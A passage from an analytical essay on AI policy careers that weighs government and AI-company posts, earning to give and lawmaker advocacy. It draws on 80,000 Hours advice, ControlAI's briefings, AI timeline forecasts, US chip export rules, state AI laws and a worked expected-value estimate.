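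A loyal official can still warn a minister about long-term risks, present unwelcome evidence, and draft a rule that does what the government says it wants. The federal employees who told 80,000 Hours that they had mostly stopped harmful policies may have done so by explaining the consequences, which is part of the job. If they did it by stalling, they were overriding the people they worked for. The charity warns that people who advance face more temptation to act dishonestly to preserve their influence or "for the greater good", and advises them to keep friends who will hold them to account.

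This objection considerably weakens the reply. If a government already wants to reduce AI risk, the entrant is free to pursue that aim fully, but so is the runner-up, and the entrant's only advantage is skill. If the government does not want to reduce it, the entrant's aims differ more from the runner-up's, but the entrant is allowed to do little more than advise. An entrant can contribute most in a government that has adopted the goal but lacks people who know how to reach it. Political appointees have somewhat more freedom because an administration chooses them partly for their views, but the runner-up would probably have similar views.

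### AI companies and earning to give

An entrant also gives up what they would have done in another job. In its 2023 advice, 80,000 Hours generally recommended a policy role at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington. It thought the companies were more relevant to AI development in the short term, and that each senior person there had more influence because the companies had fewer senior people. It also expected company staff to learn more about AI, spend less time on unrelated issues and be able to move into government fairly easily later.

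Replaceability counts against this advice. The charity says influential industry jobs attract more competition than comparable government ones, so a company is more likely to have a strong second-choice candidate. The charity also considered work inside key governments more neglected than work inside top AI companies. It acknowledged that its preference might change if the US government took a more active role, which the Federal Trade Commission's investigation suggests it has begun to do. The 2023 ranking is best treated as out of date, but the points about learning and access still hold for someone early in their career.

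Company staff must also serve their employers' aims, and may have to argue against a rule they think wise. The fact that someone else would have done so anyway does not excuse them. 80,000 Hours regretted using replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It compares the excuse to shooting someone because a hitman is about to shoot them.

Earning to give looks much better on replaceability. 80,000 Hours argues that if someone gives away 30 percent or more of their income, the money very likely would not have gone to charity otherwise, because so few people give that much. But 80,000 Hours calls this a relatively weak argument for the path. It puts more weight on two other points: some people are unusually good at earning money, and donors can move their money to whichever cause is most pressing.

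One argument for working in government rather than donating is that everyone wants more money but few people want to influence public budgets, so a talented person should be able to direct more money in government than they could earn elsewhere. As a rough comparison, someone who earns $200,000 and gives away 30 percent donates $60,000 a year. To match that, an official who fully controlled $4.6 million, the published budget per head for federal employees in Washington, would need to improve how well it is spent by 1.3 percent. If the next-best candidate would have achieved four fifths of the official's improvement, the official would need to improve it by 6.5 percent. That is within the 1 to 10 percent that 80,000 Hours guessed for a talented British civil servant, but almost no official fully controls such a budget. The comparison is less useful for AI, where rules matter more than budgets.

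### Telling lawmakers plainly or advising them quietly

The loyalty objection does not apply to outside advocates, since they argue openly for their own aims and leave the decision to people with authority. They may also be harder to replace. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a journalist covering neglected issues, whose stories other journalists very likely would not have written.

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues for warning policymakers directly that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. He designed the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent this. He argued in February that most policymakers had never heard of the risk and that AI policy organisations avoided mentioning it for fear of seeming extreme. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already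 care about staying alive, and that it is harder to get their attention, inform them and find something they can do.

His evidence is the group's British campaign. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* dates the first briefings to September 2024. By February 2026 the group had briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 had backed a statement that mentions extinction risk and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January. A month later ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. In Canada and Germany, with one staff member in each country, the number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months.

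That is a lot of access for very few people, but what it achieved is less clear. A commenter on Alfour's post counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters. A motion about the harms of AI chatbots had attracted 33. The commenter searched for what five of the supporters had said about AI and found only one speaking about superintelligence. Alfour replied that he was rebutting experts who had said politicians could not hear about extinction at all. The signatures support that narrower claim, but they don't show that plain speaking changes policy more than other methods do.

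The case for quiet work is that few people make executive decisions. A handful of officials may handle AI in a ministry, and they talk to one another, so an adviser who opens with a lecture on extinction could lose the trust of all of them in one meeting. An adviser who first helps an official with work due that month may get a call later about a more important question. This approach suits modest measures that could pass now, such as mandatory incident reporting. One bad meeting does less harm in a legislature, which has hundreds of members.

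Quiet work is even harder to evaluate than a signature campaign. Outsiders can't correct poor work if they can't see it, and an adviser who depends on access has a reason to leave out what the official does not want to hear. People also can't easily tell whether a recommendation in an official document came from the adviser, a colleague or public pressure. Alfour's approach at least produces public commitments that others can check.

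Plain warnings may be less valuable than they were in February, because lawmakers are now hearing them from elsewhere. In September Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the danger as a "gut-level question" for lawmakers and investors, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. If many more lawmakers now know about the risk, the shortage is now at the last step in Alfour's sequence, action. He acknowledges that most representatives can do little alone and need a concrete step suited to their position. Committee staff and agency officials who can turn lawmakers' concern into workable legal text would then be harder to replace than another person giving the warning.

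## Allowing for delay, low odds and reversal

Someone who would do a senior government job better than the next-best candidate still has to get the job. 80,000 Hours gives two figures for the chance of getting one, and neither comes from tracking real entrants.

The charity used "a very simplistic model" in which only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the SES, and estimated that such an employee can expect to spend 6 percent of their career in the SES, or about two and a half years out of 40. This is an average, since most employees never join and a few stay for decades. The chance of ever joining must be higher than 6 percent, because nobody spends a whole career in the SES. If members typically stay for a quarter of their careers, for instance, the chance is about one in four.

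That reasoning is sound, but the 6 percent is doubtful. 80,000 Hours does not show the calculation, and its own headcounts of about 7,000 SES positions and 370,000 federal employees in Washington give only about 2 percent. The calculation may exclude clerical and junior staff, but the article doesn't say so. If the starting figure is 2 percent, the chance of ever joining falls to about one in twelve.

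The other figure is a typical entrant's 10 percent chance of reaching a senior role. 80,000 Hours assumed this number and used it to estimate that 200 entrants would fill 20 senior posts. At 5 percent, filling those posts would take 400 entrants, and at 2 percent, 1,000. The 20 is also a judgement, based on the charity's view that at least that many senior offices will deal with advanced AI. Both the 10 percent and the earlier percentage cover senior roles of every kind, and the charity concedes that very few of the 4,000 political appointments have anything to do with AI.

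Credentials change the odds a great deal. 80,000 Hours estimated that Harvard and Yale law graduates who tried to get elected to Congress had a 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 chance, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staff. It has no such data for the SES, only the common belief in Washington that these graduates do better. The value of a credential also depends on who is in power. According to 80,000 Hours, 41 percent of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under President Biden, compared with 21 percent in President Trump's first term.

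### When most people achieve little

80,000 Hours says that to have a large social impact, an official who reaches a senior post must also be in the right place when the decision comes up, with the right expertise and the foresight to act well. AI must carry major risks or benefits, and its development must involve choices that are hard to undo. Cooperation between countries and companies must be hard enough that it won't happen on its own, but still achievable. The charity thinks these conditions are unlikely to all be met, so it expects the median person working on AI policy to have little social impact.

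80,000 Hours recommends the career despite the low odds because of its expected value. Suppose 100 people enter AI policy, 99 achieve nothing and one does 1,000 units of good. The median result is zero but the average is 10. If all 100 instead took a safer job that reliably does 5 units of good, 99 of them would do more good, but the group's total would fall by half, to 500. 80,000 Hours compares an official's influence to voting, which can be worthwhile even though one vote almost never decides an election.

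A critic can reply that AI policy has no record like that of past elections, which people can use to estimate how often one vote decides the result. If the chance of success in the example is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the average falls from 10 units to 1, and the safer job is clearly better. Watching other people's careers would not settle which number is right, because even if the chance is 1 in 100, a group of 100 careers has a 37 percent probability of containing no success.

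When people compare careers using rough estimates, the top-ranked career is often the one they have overestimated most. This danger is greater when the estimates are rougher, so someone choosing between surgery and AI policy should discount the AI policy estimate more heavily, because it is the rougher of the two.

Defenders can fairly say that a 10 percent chance of a senior post is far better than the odds of a lottery, and that many people accept similar odds when they try to become professors. The estimate of what an official would achieve once in the post is shakier. Defenders can also say that a movement sending hundreds of people into government can tolerate many failures, though the argument is weakened because those failures would not be independent. One election can remove every appointee of the losing party, and a government that loses interest in AI risk frustrates everyone who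 joined to work on it.

### Reaching influence in time

A graduate in the British civil service needs about four years to reach grade 7, a middle grade, and about 15 to reach the bottom of the senior civil service, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who starts in 2027 would reach the senior civil service in about 2042. Promotion is much faster in Congress, where an intern who starts in 2027 and does very well could have an influential policy role by 2029 or 2030.

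Even that might be too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their test is whether a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

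Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Most of the methods that Lifland and colleagues used give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. But several of the methods depend on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

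The forecasts also change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of the speed-up the group now infers at under 4 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had already moved his median date for an easier milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A particular month is therefore a poor basis for planning a career, but both updates brought the dates forward, and a newcomer could miss the key decisions even if the November forecast is two years too early.

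Governments would still have to decide what companies may do with such AI after it arrived. Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which officials would have to negotiate. But some decisions may be hard to revisit. 80,000 Hours expects the most important policy moments to come when companies first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in a particular future.

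The charity responds to the concern about delay by arguing that policy can change abruptly when a policy window opens. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. When COVID-19 struck, long-time biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted government advisers. But a window can also be slow to open. Congress took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

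80,000 Hours recommends faster routes for people who expect the main AI decisions within three to five years. They can take a short or part-time master's degree instead of a law degree, apply for a fellowship such as Horizon or TechCongress, or look for a staff job in Congress, which often requires only a bachelor's degree. 80,000 Hours thinks people overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy more often than they underestimate it. Government officials told the organization that the fastest way to gain influence is to find someone who is rising quickly, win their trust and become indispensable to them, though this depends on choosing the right person.

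These routes could put someone in place by 2029 or 2030, but would give them little influence over decisions made in 2027. 80,000 Hours warns that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones. It usually advises people to build career capital, but makes an exception for those who are highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027, because they may not have time. Anyone who fully accepts the November forecast is close to that exception, but some preparation still makes sense for someone who takes the forecast seriously without fully accepting it.

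*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, disputes the argument that everyone should concentrate on the earliest dates for advanced AI because few others are preparing for them and the danger is greater. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. An earlier date leaves less time to train people, raise money and understand the problem. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

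By this reasoning, and assuming the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.5 points there. Forethought finds it plausible that well-informed policymakers who can act immediately meet this condition. Work that takes years to have an effect, such as outreach to students, suits the later dates. Forethought describes the note as rough, and its figures for the value of the future are guesses, but the distinction between people who can act now and people who can't is useful.

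A committee staff member who already handles AI should probably take the 2027 forecast as a reason to stay. A student should expect most of their impact to come if the forecast is wrong or governments slow AI down, and should lower their estimate of that impact accordingly. If the student thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the decisive choices will come before they have any influence, only 40 percent of the estimate remains. Even that may be too high, because more people will be working on the problem by then and each will probably matter less.

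### Rules that do not last

Even if an official arrives in time and gets a rule adopted, the next administration may drop it. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, just before leaving office. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

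The controls have since tightened again. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. But it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying US companies.

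Morrison Foerster sees a long-term expansion of chip controls since October 2022, despite the reversals. Officials who worked on the original controls therefore contributed to a lasting policy, while those who worked only on the Diffusion Rule mostly did not. Few people could have known in advance which policy would last.

The new rule also shows how hard it is to be in the right office. Earlier in Trump's second term, BIS largely wrote its own chip rules, but BIS (2026) stated that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Someone who had joined the bureau to draft chip controls would not have written the new rule.

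A rule can also be suspended for most of its existence. On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The drafters' work may still have an effect, but it has had very little so far.

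State laws face a different threat, because Congress can override them. In June 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, but the ban failed. That September, California passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies and requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. But in December, Trump issued an executive order to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. New York still enacted its own transparency law, the RAISE Act, in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

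By mid-2026 the dispute had moved back to Congress. *The Flood*, Anton Leicht's essay on political spending by AI safety donors, describes a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The draft would turn the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce. In exchange, it would override many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one of them ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but thought it was never likely to pass, and he expects another large AI bill in 2027.

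If Congress passed such a bill, a state official's work could disappear from state law but survive in federal law. The official would still have achieved something, perhaps more. But blocking a bad policy, the contribution that federal employees most often reported, is no more permanent than passing a good one. People who helped defeat the ban in June 2025 faced an executive order with a similar aim six months later.

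A change of government can also end a career. In February 2025 a federal employee with nearly four years in AI policy wrote to the charity 80,000 Hours, unsure whether to stay under the new administration and already doubtful about having any effect. In *Ask a career advisor*, the adviser replied that staying could be worth it, because few government staff understood AI and the shortage might get worse. That is a reasonable argument for staying, but it does not address the employee's doubt, since their expertise would be of little use if the job gave them no chance to apply it.

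### Doing harm

80,000 Hours warns that government resists change, which makes bad policies hard to undo. The chip rules suggest that this depends on the kind of policy. An administration can suspend an agency rule within weeks, but a law stays in force until Congress has the votes to change it. An official who helps write a bad law may therefore do lasting damage.

Politicising AI safety could do damage that no repeal would fix. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht argued that AI safety had become associated with Biden-era regulation, which gave Republicans a reason to oppose it, while Democrats did not care enough to make it a priority. He warned against "poisoned wins", such as adding safety provisions to a broad state bill that later becomes unpopular for unrelated reasons. Opponents could then blame the safety movement for the whole bill. The Trahan–Obernolte draft,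 from a Democrat and a Republican, suggests that the association has not ruled out cooperation between the parties. Still, an official can easily mistake a poisoned win for a success, because the provision does pass.

False reassurance is harder to notice. Suppose an official negotiates a voluntary testing standard that every large AI company can already meet. Ministers might then cite it as proof that the risk is under control and drop plans for a stricter law. The official could point to a real achievement but would have left the public less safe. Government involvement could also push companies or countries to race each other and neglect safety, a risk that 80,000 Hours raises about AI policy work in general. It adds that officials with ties to a small community, such as effective altruism, can behave badly and damage the prospects of others in it.

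The charity advises ruling out actions that might have a large negative effect, learning from experienced people and taking on only what one is competent to do. This lowers the risk but also excludes some of the boldest options, which contribute part of the career's expected value.

### A worked estimate

The example below puts numbers on each step to show how quickly the discounts add up for one entrant who hopes to join the SES or become a political appointee. Three of the inputs come from 80,000 Hours, and the rest are illustrative.

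| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average budget per SES member or appointee, per year | $142 million | Sourced: budget per head, as calculated earlier |
| Share the official really controls | 10% | Illustrative |
| Improvement in how well that share is spent | 5% | Sourced: within the charity's guess of 1 to 10% for a British civil servant |
| Part of the improvement the next-best candidate would not have made | 50% | Illustrative |
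| Chance of reaching the post | 10% | Sourced: the charity's assumption |
| Years in the post | 10 | Illustrative |
| Chance that the change lasts | 50% | Illustrative |

$142 million × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 10 × 0.50 = $177,500

This figure is the expected value of a whole career, measured in better-used public money. The donor in the earlier comparison, who gives away $60,000 a year, would give more than that within three years. If the official fully controlled the budget, the result would be $1.775 million, about what the same donor would give in 30 years. But full control is unrealistic. Donors can also choose the most effective charity they can find, while officials mostly improve programmes that someone else has chosen.

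The inputs are uncertain enough to change the estimate greatly. Changing only the improvement in spending from 1 to 10 percent raises it from $35,500 to $355,000. A 10 percent chance of ten years in the post is an average of one year per entrant, which is between the 0.8 years implied by the charity's headcounts and the 2.4 years implied by its 6 percent figure. The estimate also leaves out harm. If three in ten changes did as much harm as each of the others did good, the result would fall to $71,000. Nor does the estimate count any benefit from work in junior posts or from the 90 percent of entrants who never reach a senior one.

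The largest omission is rules, on which the case for AI policy mostly rests. The same fractions give a rough idea of what one rule would add. Multiplying a 10 percent chance of getting the post, 10 percent control over the decision, a 5 percent improvement, the half of that improvement a replacement would not have made, and a 50 percent chance that it lasts gives 1 in 8,000. The entrant's expected contribution would be $125,000 for a rule worth $1 billion to society, and $12.5 million, about 70 times the budget estimate, for one that prevented $100 billion of damage. 80,000 Hours does not estimate what a good AI rule is worth, although that figure matters more than any other in this calculation.
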